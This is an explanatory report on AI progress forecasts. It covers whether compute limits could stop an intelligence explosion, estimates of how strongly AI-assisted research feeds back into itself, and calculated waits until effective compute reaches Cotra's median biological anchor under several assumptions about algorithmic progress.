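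In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether labour can replace compute. Their baseline analysis suggests that it easily can, but they say compute could still be a bottleneck if progress requires experiments on the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

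Forethought tentatively expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would have little effect early on but could stop the acceleration after a few orders of magnitude of progress. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. That would cover most of the 5.7 orders of magnitude between a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and Cotra's median anchor.

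### AI doing AI research in 2026

Newer models of the feedback loop use evidence from AI systems that already help with research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research has to become each time AI gets better. They measure capability on an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. From past data, they estimate that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, and that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least

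1/6.5 ≈ 15%.

Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which makes the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. AI would still speed up research, but progress would eventually slow unless staff or compute kept growing. They think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The evidence on how much AI speeds up research is mixed. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and people often misjudge their own productivity. In AI developers' own tests, AI systems generally beat people who have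 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

This suggests that AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" to end when the easy improvements run out. For example, if the software that controls the chips runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can only double that efficiency. The largest gains would have to come from new designs and training methods, which are harder to test.

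Tadepalli distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computation. Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, a developer would have to spread the same chips over more work. If it became more efficient but people still had to do some tasks, those tasks would slow down the rest.

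He estimates that the range of tasks is growing at about 3.5 times the required rate, but that efficiency is growing at only 1.07 times the required rate. With so little margin, small errors in the data can change the answer. Software progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against treating this as a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. His analysis also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it does not answer the main objection to an intelligence explosion.

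After a plateau, AI systems doing research would compete with experiments for chips. A developer with a growing budget can pay for both, but when the number of chips is fixed, each additional AI researcher leaves less compute for testing ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had already grown a hundredfold in six months.

### The wait for Cotra's median anchor

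The effect of algorithms on a long forecast is easy to calculate. Algorithmic progress multiplies training compute, so the growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. From 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, effective compute has to grow by a factor of about 460,000, whose natural logarithm is 13.0, to reach the anchor at 10³⁴·³⁶ FLOP. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the wait is

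13.0 / (ln 1.4 + ln 3) = 13.0 / (0.336 + 1.099) ≈ 9 years.

If algorithmic progress depends on compute alone, it slows down as much as compute growth does, from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Its own rate then falls to

1.099 × (ln 1.4 / ln 3.55) ≈ 0.292,

or 1.34-fold a year, and the wait is

13.0 / (0.336 + 0.292) ≈ 21 years.

The next table adds two cases in which progress depends on staff as well as compute. Both use Whitfill and colleagues' weights but start from the same threefold rate.

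| Algorithms after 2028 | Gain per year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further improvement | none | 39 years | 2067 |
| Slow down, and staff numbers level off too | 1.18× | 26 years | 2054 |
| Slow down in proportion to compute | 1.34× | 21 years | 2049 |
| Slow down, but staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year | 1.9× | 13 years | 2041 |
| Keep improving at the recent rate | 3× | 9 years | 2037 |

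Even with the most pessimistic slowdown in algorithmic progress, the wait is about a third shorter than with hardware improvements alone. The proportional case may slightly understate algorithmic progress, because that progress would take time to adjust to slower compute growth. If doubling the experiments doubles the rate of progress at any given level of efficiency, this delay shortens the wait from 21 years to about 19.

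All these figures count only improvements after 2028. Cotra's anchor assumes the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison should also include progress since then. Improving threefold a year for eight years multiplies efficiency by about 6,600, which would reduce the remaining gap to a factor of 70. Closing it would then take about seven years with proportional slowing, or three years if progress continued at the recent rate. Starting the count in 2020 instead of 2028 makes a larger difference than most of the disagreements about what happens after the plateau. But using the earlier date assumes that gains measured mainly on predicting text apply equally to the much longer tasks behind many of Cotra's anchors.

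### Effective compute and biological totals

A model trained with 10³⁴·³⁶ FLOP of effective compute performs as well as one trained with that many operations using older algorithms, though its own training may have used fewer operations. Comparing effective compute with Cotra's neural-network anchors is reasonable because those anchors assume a particular set of algorithms. The comparison makes less sense for totals that describe a biological process.

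For childhood compute, better language model training does not reduce the work of simulating a brain's metabolism. A faster simulation method might, but progress in language models is weak evidence of progress in simulation. Algorithms do matter if the goal is to match an adult's abilities instead of copying a brain. The natural baseline is then the child's own way of learning, and nobody knows how efficient that is compared with the algorithms of 2020 or 2028. Evolution compute has a similar problem, because estimates of progress in language models don't measure how much of evolution's search a developer could skip.

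Effective compute also depends on which older algorithm a researcher chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the best methods of 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of that year's models, but only about ten times as efficient as an early transformer trained according to Kaplan's advice. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore count as 3 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP by the first comparison and 10²⁶ by the second. The first multiplier would be higher at a larger scale. A count of operations in the brain has no reference algorithm, so whether effective compute has passed a biological total can depend entirely on which algorithm the researcher chose.
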